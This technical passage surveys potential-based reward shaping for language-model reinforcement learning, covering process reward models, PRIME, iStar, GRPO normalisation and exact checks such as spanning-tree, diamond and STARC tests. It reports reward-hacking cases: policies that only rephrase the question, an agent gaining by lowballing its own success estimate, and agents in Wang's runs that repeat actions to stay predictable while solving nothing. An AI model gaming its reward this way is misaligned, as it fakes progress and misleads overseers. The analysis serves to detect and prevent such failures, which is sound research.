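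They checked this on a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols. With a prover of suitable strength, the network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 training iterations, compared with more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. Much weaker or stronger provers gave no such advantage.

On mathematics problems, language models with two and nine billion parameters were over 7% more accurate when trained with both rewards than with the outcome reward alone, and the smaller model reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The paper's conclusion gives slightly lower figures, 6% and five to six times. The two-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both sizes, even though the models in training overtook it after a few updates. Earlier attempts to use automatically trained PRMs as dense rewards had gained only 1–2%.

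These gains support rewarding progress step by step, but they don't test the cancelling sum, which this training method never used. Another experiment by Setlur and colleagues is closer to the 12-step example. They rewarded each step with a strong prover's probability of success instead of the change in that probability. A strong prover can recover from almost any beginning, so a step that only rephrases the question earns nearly the full reward. If the probability stayed at 0.95, ten such steps would earn a total of 9.5, whereas rewarding the changes between them would give nothing. The trained models only rephrased the question and did not solve it.

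## Potentials that change with the policy, and training that rescales rewards

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because the policy starts to produce text unlike the PRM's training data. Designers therefore often keep training the PRM alongside the policy, so the potential changes during training. The optimality guarantee can still hold, but only if the agent can't gain from these changes.

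### Subtracting the old value

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the static theorem to potentials that depend on time as well as on the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

Here t is the time the agent arrives in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The sum still telescopes as long as the agent loses the same potential when it leaves a state as it gained when it arrived, even if that state's potential has changed in between. The training program therefore has to store the potential it used on arrival.

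Suppose γ is 1 and the agent enters B when B has a potential of 1. Before the agent leaves, an update lowers this potential to 0.4. If the program subtracts the stored value of 1 when the agent leaves, the agent gains nothing from the visit. If it subtracts the new value, the agent keeps 0.6. A novelty score might fall like this on every visit and recover while the agent is away, which would let the agent collect 0.6 on every lap of a loop through B.

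The potential must still be bounded and equal zero when an episode ends, and the agent must not be able to influence the potential's starting value. Shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial Q-values, because no single set of initial values can match a potential that keeps changing.

For language models, the stored-value rule is easy to follow. If the PRM changes only between batches and one version scores each whole response, every response has a consistent potential.

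### When the policy determines its own potential

Devlin and Kudenko's proof compares policies under the same changing potential. If each policy has its own potential, Φ_π, the shaped return is

J′(π) = J(π) − Φ_π(s₀),

and the last term is no longer the same for every policy. Suppose the potential is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. An agent that starts by reporting 0.1 instead of 0.6 gains 0.5 without getting any better at the task.

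If the agent writes its estimates down, we can treat them as part of the state. The potential is then a fixed function of the text again, and the estimates cancel as long as the designer sets the potential to zero before the agent writes anything and at the end. If the agent's own output determines the potential at either point, the guarantee fails.

### When a log-probability ratio is safe

A popular way to obtain step rewards without labelling steps is to compare the probabilities that two language models give to the same step:

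step reward = β log[π_φ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)].

The reference model, π_ref, is often the policy before reinforcement learning. The other model, π_φ, has learned to favour successful responses, and β sets the scale.

This reward has a useful form if π_φ is the best policy for a particular objective: the average outcome reward R, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response y to a prompt x by e^(R(y)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Let

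V(s) = β log(average of e^(R(y)/β)),

where the average is over the ways the reference model might complete s. The best policy's probability for a step that leads to s′ is then

π_φ(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × e^((V(s′) − V(s))/β),

so the step reward equals V(s′) − V(s). For a completed response, V(y) is just R(y). If we count R as a reward on the last step and set the potential to V before the end and 0 at the end, the same step reward becomes

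outcome reward + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole response it adds up to R(y) − V(x), the outcome minus a constant for the prompt.

For example, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.455, so e^(1/β) is 9. The reference model starts with step X or step Y equally often. It then answers correctly 80% of the time after X and 20% of the time after Y.

| Response | Reward for opening | Reward for the rest | Total |
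|---|---|---|---|
| X, then correct | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| X, then wrong | 0.18 | −0.91 | −0.73 |
| Y, then correct | −0.30 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Y, then wrong | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.73 |

Opening with X earns more at first, but the total depends only on whether the answer is correct.

If π_φ is not the best policy for R, the log ratios can add up to something else. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that, for any π_φ, the running total of the ratios is a soft value like V, but for the reward that π_φ has implicitly learned, R_φ(y) = β log[π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)]. This reward may differ from the true outcome.

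Suppose π_φ has learned to open with X 95% of the time but finishes solutions no better than the reference model. X then earns 0.455 × log 1.9 = 0.29, Y earns 0.455 × log 0.1 = −1.05, and the remaining steps earn nothing. With the outcome reward added, a wrong answer that opens with X gets 0.29, while a correct one that opens with Y gets −0.05. If the policy can solve a problem only by starting with Y, the combined reward is higher for a wrong answer that opens with X than for a correct answer.

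### PRIME: keeping the final potential

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used these ratios to train a language model on mathematics and programming. In their method, PRIME, the PRM starts as a copy of the reference model, so its step rewards are all zero at first. After each batch, a program checks the final results, and training raises R_φ for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. The training loss has no target value for R_φ, so two correct solutions may receive different totals.

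After 240 steps, a model with seven billion parameters averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training with outcome rewards only. Each step took about 28% longer. Updating the PRM was important. When Cui and colleagues trained a PRM in advance and kept it fixed, it judged solutions well at first but became less accurate as the policy changed. The PRMs they kept updating became more accurate.

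One of their comparisons amounts to a test of the terminal condition. Let v be the running total of the PRM's step rewards. Two of the ways they tried to credit a token were:

| Version | Credit for a token |
|---|---|
| PRM as a baseline | outcome − v(text before the token) |
| PRM as a reward | outcome + v(whole response) − v(text before the token) |

The baseline version is exactly what a potential-based reward with a final potential of zero would give. The reward version, which keeps the final potential, did much better.

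This result makes sense because v(text before the token), like the prover's probability before a step, doesn't depend on the model's choice. Subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The two versions differ only in v(whole response), the PRM's learned estimate of the outcome, so PRIME's advantage over the baseline version came from that term, the part of the reward that has no guarantee.

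PRIME also subtracts b, the average process reward of the other solutions to the same problem, from each token's process reward. A token's credit includes the rewards of the tokens after it, so b is subtracted more times when more text follows. If b is −0.0005, adding 400 tokens with zero process reward raises the credit of the tokens before them by 0.2. The length of a solution can therefore affect its reward even if the PRM is accurate.

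### iStar: a claim that the final version dropped

PRIME scores single tokens. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces iStar, which scores whole actions, each including the reasoning before it. iStar trains the PRM on pairs of runs, one better than the other. Its π_ref is a snapshot of the policy from just before the update, so both models in the ratio change during training.

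An earlier version, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), claimed that these rewards are potential-based and preserve the optimal policies. The argument assumes that the PRM has reached the global optimum of its training loss, and it uses a fixed reference model. For a complete run τ, this leaves the extra term

β[log π_ref(τ) − log π_old(τ)],

where π_old is the snapshot. The paper removes this term by setting the snapshot equal to the current policy. But the term disappears only if the snapshot equals the fixed reference model. Otherwise, its average over the snapshot's own runs is a penalty for having moved away from the reference model, and such a penalty can change which policy is best.

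The actual training loss solves this problem by using the snapshot as the reference throughout. But the PRM would still have to reach its optimum, and it gets only one training step between policy updates. If successful runs are always preferred to failed ones, the loss has no finite optimum, because a larger gap between the two always lowers it.

The 2026 version no longer makes the claim. It shows only that the PRM's loss matches a standard preference model, in which the chance of preferring one run to another depends on the difference between their total step rewards. This result describes how the PRM learns but doesn't establish which policy its rewards favour.

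The method still worked well. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Liu and colleagues reached 86.5% success, compared with 77.4% for the same training algorithm with outcome rewards only. In a box-pushing puzzle, the figures were 91.7% and 86.3%. When combined with GRPO, iStar credits each action only with its own step reward, after subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so the update never uses the total that the theory describes.

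### An agent that made its world predictable

This division can make a small step reward have a large effect. Wang (2026) studied this in 74 training runs in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, and publicly registered predictions before the runs finished. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks that lasts at most 50 steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing.

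At each step, the agent also had to predict part of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score, Φₜ, between 0 and 1. The agent then received the change in this score,

λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1.

Over an episode these rewards add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀), which always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The reward looks potential-based but isn't, because the agent's own predictions determine both Φ₀ and Φ_T. Still, the sum seems too small to matter next to a reward of 10.

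All eleven runs that kept this reward under ordinary standard-deviation normalisation collapsed. They covered three sizes of the Qwen3 language model, three values of λ, groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts, and both ALFWorld and WebShop. The count excludes a small synthetic environment, where the agent's success rate was already low. The table shows results for groups of four on ALFWorld. The success rates come from 140 games played after training, and the last column comes from checks during training.

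| Model size | Success without prediction reward | Success with prediction reward | Training step when success reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 0.0% | 30 |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 0.7% | 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0.0% | 65 |

By the end, prediction accuracy on ALFWorld was 100% and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy one, and visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. It also made far fewer invalid moves, which made it look better behaved even though it solved no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which the brain minimises surprise: why people don't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

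The two larger models improved for the first 20 to 25 steps and then declined. A developer who saw only those early steps could have concluded that the reward was helping.

### How dividing by the spread cancels λ

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its usual form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, so only their prediction rewards differ. Let sᵢ be the total change in Φ during attempt i, and suppose the four values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.258.

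| Attempt | sᵢ | Reward minus average, λ = 0.1 | Reward minus average, λ = 0.01 | After dividing, either λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.03 | −0.003 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 1.16 |

The last column is the same for both values because λ appears above and below the line:

(λsᵢ − λs̄)/(λσ) = (sᵢ − s̄)/σ.

Here s̄ is the average of the sᵢ and σ is their standard deviation. GRPO also adds a constant, 0.000001 in these runs, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Reducing λ therefore has almost no effect until the spread of the rewards is about that small.

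If attempt 1 instead completes the task, the standard deviation rises to about 5, and the gap between attempts 2 and 4 shrinks from 1.55 to 0.008. Prediction therefore counts for almost 200 times as much when every attempt fails as when one succeeds. As the agent becomes more predictable, it succeeds less often, so more groups consist entirely of failures and the pressure to be predictable grows. In the run with groups of eight, the share of all-failure groups rose to 100%.

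In the experiments, GRPO pooled all the steps from a group's attempts, up to 200 for a group of four, and compared their individual rewards instead of the totals for whole attempts. This allows much larger scores. With four values, no score can exceed 1.5 after division by the standard deviation, but with 200 the limit is about 14. Wang measured scores of 5 to 9 in either direction.

The pooling also meant that the telescoping sum never entered the calculation. When the agent acts, the previous score Φₜ₋₁ is already fixed, so it can raise the current step's reward only by raising Φₜ. It can do this by predicting better or by choosing an action with a predictable result, such as repeating its last action.

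Wang tested whether λ matters by varying it tenfold:

| λ | Largest scores after dividing | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

These results fit the algebra but do not prove that the prediction reward dominated the spread. The agent also lost 0.1 for each invalid action, and if this penalty had dominated, λ would have made no difference either. Each term's contribution was not recorded. But the runs without a prediction reward had the same penalty and never collapsed, so the prediction reward is the likely cause.

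### Removing the division

Wang then changed one setting so that GRPO still subtracted the average but no longer divided by the standard deviation. The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter model on the same 140 games.

| Prediction reward | Divides by standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 44.1% (mean of three runs) |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 52.9% |
| No | No | 57.9% |
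| Yes | Yes, but ignores groups where every attempt fails | 40.7% |

Without the division, the collapse disappeared, but the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit. Ignoring groups of failures also prevented the collapse. PRIME uses a similar filter that keeps only problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that the usual version of PRIME doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

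These changes have to come early. When Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero for another 50 training steps. Slowly reducing λ to zero also failed, although the agent was left with about 40% success when the reduction finished during the early period of improvement.

Tests of other training algorithms suggest that dividing by each group's standard deviation causes the collapse, though each test was a single run. Training collapsed with an algorithm that compares steps within smaller groups but still divides by each group's standard deviation. It did not collapse with three others: one estimates values with a separate network, one only subtracts the group's average, and one divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

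In WebShop, the task reward is a score between 0 and 1, so a collapse does not require groups in which every attempt earns exactly zero. In the easier version, success was 1.0% with the prediction reward and 60.4% without it. Keeping the prediction reward but removing the division brought success back to 59.4%.

### Limits of the variance criterion

From these results, Wang proposed a *variance criterion*. Under this kind of normalisation, a dense reward is dangerous to the extent that it keeps varying within groups while its variation dominates the scores. The criterion explains all the collapses caused by the prediction reward, but it does not reliably predict how much harm a new signal will do.

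Random rewards with the same variance lowered success to 23.4% but did not cause a collapse, apparently because the agent could not influence them. However, an agent's ability to influence its reward isn't enough to cause a collapse. Wang also rewarded increases in prediction accuracy without penalizing decreases, the same flaw as in the bicycle reward. That agent could collect reward indefinitely, yet it completed 32.1% of the games. A reward for recalling earlier information met the same conditions and ended level with the baseline, at 44.3%. Wang could not explain what separates these signals from the one that caused the collapse.

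iStar is a further reason for caution. It improved on GRPO even though its step rewards go through the same kind of division. It normalises outcome and step rewards separately, however, so the step rewards cannot take over the outcome score in the way they did in Wang's runs.

A collapse can also happen without a prediction reward. In another set of runs, Wang trained the agent to reproduce the correct predictions as ordinary text, in addition to the usual reinforcement learning. This raised average success from 44.1% to 59.5% in the four-billion-parameter model, but nonsense targets worked at least as well, so the improvement did not come from the information in the predictions. In the eight-billion-parameter model, success fell to zero in two of three runs with correct targets, a failure that the variance criterion does not cover.

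All the runs used one family of models, one type of prediction and about a quarter of the usual amount of training. Most variants had only one run, so small differences between them mean little. The evidence for the collapse is much stronger, since it occurred at every model size and in both main environments.

### Which policy is best, and where training ends up

The theorem about potentials is about how policies rank and doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of modern training that make it necessary to check whether the theorem's guarantee still applies.

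Wang's experiment shows that training can fail even when the best policy for the combined reward is nearly optimal for the task. The total prediction rewards of any two episodes differ by at most 0.2, so that policy can lose at most 0.2 of task return, or 2 percentage points of success when a success earns 10. Yet the success rate ended near zero. Successful policies still earned far more combined reward than the one the agent learned, but training on the normalised scores pushed the agent away from them.

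A true potential does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose γ is 1, the potential is zero at the end, and four attempts at the same task all fail. Each attempt's shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), so if GRPO compares totals, the totals cancel. If it compares single steps, the rewards still differ, and dividing by their standard deviation scales even small differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

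GRPO can also make small errors large, because it divides by the standard deviation when it compares totals. If the potentials left over at the end of the four failed attempts differ by only 0.001, the division makes those differences as large as the ones in the example above.

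## Exact checks on a known state space

If a designer can list every state and every move, a computer can check before training whether a dense reward is potential-based. This is often practical for grid worlds, small games and task checklists. If the reward passes, the check can output the potential, and anyone can confirm the result by putting that potential into the formula. If it fails, most checks output two routes with different totals, which show the designer what an agent could exploit.

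### Listing the states

Each state on the list needs enough detail to determine the reward. Suppose the agent can collect the bonus for A→B in the four-state task only once per episode. The list then needs two versions of A, one for before the agent collects the bonus and one for after. Similarly, Bahrpeyma notes that a potential that depends on the current step of a plan may seem to change over time, but it is fixed once the state includes that step.

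With two versions of A, the one-time bonus is potential-based. The first version of A has potential −1 and every other state has potential 0, so the bonus is 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 on the first move and 0 on later moves. The bonus is safe because the agent can't avoid collecting it. If the agent could also go directly from A to G for no bonus, the reward would fail the check.

The list also has to include the terminal condition. Jenner and colleagues model an ending as a state that leads only to itself, as G does. To cover several kinds of ending, we can add a state called End that leads to itself, and have every final state, including failures and timeouts, lead to End. These extra moves all have zero shaping reward, so a potential can fit them only if it meets the terminal condition.

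If episodes have a time limit, each state must also include the number of steps taken. Suppose the four-state task stops after four steps, when an agent that loops is at B. The potential there is 1, so the earlier potential-based reward gives the agent a total of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, while going to the goal still gives 0. If the goal is worth only 0.7, looping returns more than going to the goal (0.66 versus 0.63), and a check that listed only the four positions would miss this.

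A quick first test is to look for two actions that lead from s to the same s′ but earn different shaping rewards, since any such pair shows that the rewards don't come from a state potential.

### Adding up loops

Without discounting, shaping rewards that come from a potential add up to zero around any loop, because the agent returns to the potential it started from. A check for this must also include loops that use some moves backwards, with the sign of those moves' rewards reversed. Otherwise it would miss a difference in total shaping reward between A→G and A→B→G when the agent can't return to A.

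Even a small task can have far too many loops to list, but a few basic ones are enough. To find them, we choose a *spanning tree*, a set of moves that connects all the states without forming a loop. We give one state potential 0 and work outwards, adding the shaping reward for each tree move. *Duality and Nonlinear Graph Laplacians* (2015) does this with a breadth-first search, which visits nearby states before distant ones. Each move u→v outside the tree then closes one basic loop, whose sum is

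e = F(u, v) − [Φ(v) − Φ(u)].

The potential differences cancel in any larger loop, leaving only the errors e from its moves outside the tree. If every basic loop sums to zero, all these errors are zero, so every other loop sums to zero.

*Coordinatewise Balanced Covering for Linear Gain Graphs* (2026) explains that the number of basic loops in a graph is the number of moves, minus the number of states, plus the number of separate parts. The four-state task therefore has 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 basic loops. The progress bonus adds up to 1 around A→B→C→A and 0 around G→G. Because the first sum is not zero, the bonus does not come from a true potential. A connected task with 10,000 states and 40,000 moves has 30,001 basic loops, which a computer can check in one pass through the moves.

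With discounting, a loop doesn't have to add up to zero. If a loop of n moves starts and ends at s, its discounted total is L = γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s), so

Φ(s) = −L/(1 − γⁿ).

If the bonus comes from a potential Φ, every loop through s must give the same value for Φ(s), whatever the loop's length. Suppose the agent can also stand still at A for no bonus. Standing still implies Φ(A) = 0, while the loop through B and C implies Φ(A) = −1/0.271 ≈ −3.69, so no potential can produce the bonuses on both loops.

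In the original task, the agent can't stand still at A, and no two loops through the same state imply different potentials for it. The loops imply a potential of −2.99 for B and 0 for G. The move B→G is not on any loop, and its reward is 0, but these potentials would require it to be 2.99. With discounting, checking loops can therefore prove that a reward fails, but proving that it passes also requires checking the moves between loops. The spanning-tree shortcut doesn't carry over directly either, because a move's discount depends on its position in the loop.

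### Solving for the potential

A more complete test writes one equation, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s, s′), for every possible move. For the progress bonus, the equations are

0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 1
0.9Φ(C) − Φ(B) = 0
0.9Φ(A) − Φ(C) = 0
0.9Φ(G) − Φ(B) = 0
0.9Φ(G) − Φ(G) = 0.

The last equation gives Φ(G) = 0. The fourth then gives Φ(B) = 0, the second Φ(C) = 0, and the third Φ(A) = 0. Substituting these values into the first equation gives 0 = 1, so no potential produces the bonus.

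Any linear solver can find this contradiction, but with discounting there is a simpler method that also finds the two routes:

1. Choose one move out of each state. Following these moves from any state gives a reference route.
2. Set Φ(s) to minus the discounted total of F along the reference route from s. In a finite task, this route eventually enters a loop, so the formula for a repeated loop gives its total.
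3. For every other move, calculate Δ = F(s, s′) − [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

If every Δ is zero, Φ is the certificate. If a move has a nonzero Δ, taking it and then following the reference route earns exactly Δ more shaping reward than following the reference route from the start. The method can't reject a valid reward, because a bounded potential gives every run from s, including the reference route, a total of −Φ(s).

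Here are both rewards from the four-state task, with A→B, B→G, C→A and G→G as the reference moves. The only move left to check is B→C.

| | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(G) | 0 | 0 |
| Φ(B) | 0 | 1 |
| Φ(A) | −1 | 0 |
| Φ(C) | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Required reward for B→C | −0.81 | −0.55 |
| Actual reward for B→C | 0 | −0.55 |
| Δ | 0.81 | 0 |

The values in the second column exactly match the original potentials. For the bonus, the counterexample is a path that goes from B around the loop once and then to G, which collects 0.81 more than going directly from B to G. Repeating the loop forever raises the difference to 0.81/0.271 = 2.99, the gap found earlier for B.

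The running time grows in proportion to the number of moves. Without discounting, the total along a reference route may not be finite, so the spanning tree is better.

Rounding errors can add up over a run. If every Δ lies between −ε and ε, the totals of two runs from the same state can differ by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. A designer should therefore choose the tolerance based on the total error it allows over a whole run.

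The equations can also be too strict when chance decides where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability, and the shaping reward is 1 for B and −1 for C. The agent can't choose between them, and the average is zero, so the shaping reward doesn't change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues call a change in reward *S′-redistribution* if it preserves each action's average reward. We can allow for such changes by writing one equation per state and action and averaging both sides over the possible next states. A solution then guarantees safety only for the transition probabilities used in the averages. If the chance of reaching B rises to 60%, the action earns an average shaping reward of 0.2.

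### Comparing two-step routes

It is also possible to test a reward without finding a potential. Jenner and colleagues define a *diamond* as a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end, such as right then up and up then right on a grid. The *curl* of the diamond is the difference between their discounted totals:

[F(s, u) + γF(u, t)] − [F(s, v) + γF(v, t)].

For a potential-based reward, both totals are γ²Φ(t) − Φ(s), so the curl is zero. If the curl isn't zero, the diamond's two routes are a counterexample to the claim that the reward is potential-based.

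The test can detect a missing discount factor. Suppose a grid's potential is 0.1 times the column number, and the designer rewards the undiscounted change in potential. Moving right then earns 0.1 and moving up earns 0. With γ = 0.9, moving right then up returns 0.1, but moving up then right returns 0.09.

A zero curl everywhere proves that a reward is potential-based only if the task is *diamond-complete*. This means that whenever the agent can move from s to either u or v, it can reach some common state from both in one more step. We can then extend any two n-step runs from the same state until they meet, and because the curl is zero on every diamond between them, the extended runs have equal totals. The extensions begin after n steps, so their discounted contribution vanishes as n grows, and the original infinite runs have equal totals too.

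A task is diamond-complete if the agent can undo every move, because both u and v then lead back to s. A one-way goal usually breaks this condition. The four-state task contains no diamonds because no two of its two-step routes share both a start and an end. The progress bonus therefore passes the test even though it isn't potential-based.

The test can also miss a violation of the terminal condition. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor with a goal at one end must move at every step and receives 0.1 per step until it reaches the goal. Every diamond has zero curl, yet with γ = 0.9 the agent can collect a discounted total of 1 by walking back and forth forever. If the agent could also wait beside the goal for 0.1, waiting and then entering would return 0.19, while entering and then staying would return 0.1. These two routes form a diamond, so the test would detect the violation.

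The diamond test is most useful for locating a fault, because each failure involves only four moves. If each state has d moves, the test compares about d² two-step routes per state. Solving for the potential usually takes less computation and doesn't require diamond-completeness.

### Measuring the remainder

When the equations have no exact solution, solving them by least squares produces the split described earlier. Jenner and colleagues calculate the remainder from a balance condition that gives one linear equation per state. With equal weights on all moves, the remainders on a state's outgoing moves must add up to γ times the sum of the remainders on its incoming moves.

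The table shows two versions of the remainder of the progress bonus, one that treats G like any other state and one that fixes G's potential at 0. The second column is the discounted number of times an agent makes each move when it loops forever from A, minus the same count for an agent that goes to the goal.

| Move | Difference in visits | Remainder, G unrestricted | Remainder, Φ(G) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
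| A→B | 2.69 | 0.077 | 0.258 |
| B→C | 3.32 | 0.095 | 0.319 |
| C→A | 2.99 | 0.086 | 0.287 |
| B→G | −0.90 | −0.026 | −0.086 |
| G→G | −8.10 | −0.233 | 0 |

In both versions, the remainder is proportional to the difference in visits wherever the potentials are free to vary. If we multiply the difference in visits by either remainder and sum the products, we get the same gap of 2.69 as before. The unrestricted remainders are small because they spread this gap over many discounted visits, especially to G.

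The unrestricted version doesn't meet the terminal condition because it gives G a potential of −2.33. Its potential-based part therefore adds a reward of 0.233 on every step after the agent reaches the goal. If the episode ends at G, the agent never receives those rewards, and the supposedly safe part favours looping by 1.89. With Φ(G) fixed at 0, the potential-based part contributes 0.82 on both routes.

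Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, tested a similar projection on states arranged in a ring. When the rewards matched a potential, the remainder fell to numerical zero. When they changed the reward on one move, it settled at a positive value. Their formula for a potential difference is Φ(s′) − γΦ(s), with the discount on the old state. This suits their analysis of errors in value estimates, but it would reject a safe shaping reward. For the potential-based reward in the four-state task, it would require a reward of −0.18 for B→C instead of −0.55.

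Large problems need an efficient solver. Without discounting, the equations form a symmetric diagonally dominant (SDD) system, which *A Simple, Combinatorial Algorithm for Solving SDD Systems in Nearly-Linear Time* (2013) shows how to solve efficiently. Discounting can break diagonal dominance at states with many moves in and few out, such as goals, so a general sparse least-squares solver is safer.

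### Distances between rewards

Researchers have also developed distances for comparing two reward functions without training a policy on either. These methods first remove any potential-based part of each reward. For a shaping reward on a known state space, the reward left after this step is more informative than the final distance from a reward of zero.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). When the reward doesn't depend on the action, its removal step is

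C(s, s′) = F(s, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (overall average reward).

For a potential-based reward, every entry of C is zero. The averages cover all pairs of states, including moves that are impossible in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues include these moves because they might become possible in another. But *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that in a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable moves are possible. The designer therefore has to supply rewards for thousands of moves that never happen. The averages must also use the same distribution for starting and next states, or part of the potential remains.

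EPIC then calculates the distance between the two cleaned rewards as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. This doesn't work for a reward that is zero everywhere, because calculating ρ requires dividing by the reward's standard deviation, which is also zero. We can still check whether every entry of C is zero, or measure the distance between the outcome reward and the outcome reward plus F.

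The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) is designed to avoid impossible moves by averaging over the states that can follow s and s′. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), who introduce a third family of distances in *STARC*, show that one of DARD's terms can still involve impossible moves. They also found it unclear whether two rewards with the same cleaned form must differ only by a potential.

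STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version of its removal step chooses any fixed policy, calculates its value V(s) when F is the only reward, and forms

average of [F(s, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)],

where the average is over the possible next states. If the policy follows the reference route and nothing is random, this is the same as Δ. STARC needs the transition probabilities, but impossible moves don't affect it.

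The table shows the largest absolute value left on the five possible moves after each of the three removal steps on the four-state task. EPIC weights all states equally, DARD weights both choices at B equally, and STARC uses the reference route. Except on A→B, the bonus is zero on every move, including impossible ones. For the potential-based reward, the designer might fill in the impossible moves with the potential formula or with zeros.

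| Method | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward, formula | Potential-based reward, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.69 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DARD | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| STARC | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

When the designer assigns zero reward to impossible moves, EPIC and DARD both flag the safe reward. DARD also gives the unsafe progress bonus a zero on every possible move, so a zero there does not prove that a reward is safe. STARC separates the two rewards correctly whatever values the designer assigns to impossible moves.

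STARC also defines a distance from the zero reward, but this distance doesn't measure how much an agent could gain from a faulty shaping reward. After the removal step, STARC divides each nonzero reward by its size and leaves a zero reward unchanged. If it uses the same measure for size and distance, every faulty shaping reward is at distance 1 from zero, whether an agent could gain 0.001 or 1,000 from it.

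The size before this division is more useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that one valid measure of it is

highest average return − lowest average return,

where F is the only reward. It is zero exactly when F can't influence the choice of policy in that environment. For the progress bonus, starting from A, it equals the gap of 2.69. A dynamic program can calculate both extremes, and the policies that achieve them are the counterexample.

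Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating value functions can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which defeats the purpose of a quick comparison. This objection matters less for a known state space, where solving one linear system gives the values and the running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions. The extra work also seems worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks with 32 states and four actions, and measured how well each distance tracked the return lost by training on the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

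Comparing the outcome reward R with R + F is a narrower test than testing F alone. The STARC distance between them is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in that environment. For example, F = 0.5R passes because it multiplies the outcome reward by 1.5, even though it isn't potential-based. This makes the comparison the better test for a process reward whose total equals the outcome minus a constant, such as the change in a prover's chance of success. But the result applies only to that outcome reward, so the designer has to repeat the test if the task changes.

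## Checks on learned rewards and large state spaces

A learned reward model usually scores images or text, so it has too many possible input states for any computer to list. A designer can still run a policy, record its transitions and examine the shaping reward for each one. This sample can show that the shaping reward is not potential-based, but proving that it is requires checking every transition the agent can reach.

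Three sample-based tests follow from the theorem. The designer can fit a potential to the recorded rewards, compare the total process reward of different completions of one prompt, or train a policy on the process reward alone.

### What a sample can show

One recorded move is rarely enough to show that a reward is not potential-based, because some potential will almost always fit it, so the check compares two runs. Jenner and colleagues call a reward *finitely conservative* if any two finite runs with the same start, end and length have the same discounted total. Every potential-based reward has this property, since both totals equal γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) for runs of n moves. If two recorded runs share a start, an end and a length but have different totals, the reward is therefore not potential-based. Without discounting, the lengths don't have to match. If the scores are partly random, as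 when a program samples continuations, the designer has to average repeated scores first, or noise will look like a violation.

Runs that fit a potential, however many there are, do not prove that the reward comes from one. Suppose every recorded run in the four-state task comes from an agent that goes straight to the goal. The sample then contains only A→B, B→G and G→G, and a potential of −1 for A and 0 for B and G fits the progress bonus perfectly. A million more runs of this agent would fit just as well, because the fault shows only when the agent moves from B to C and back to A.

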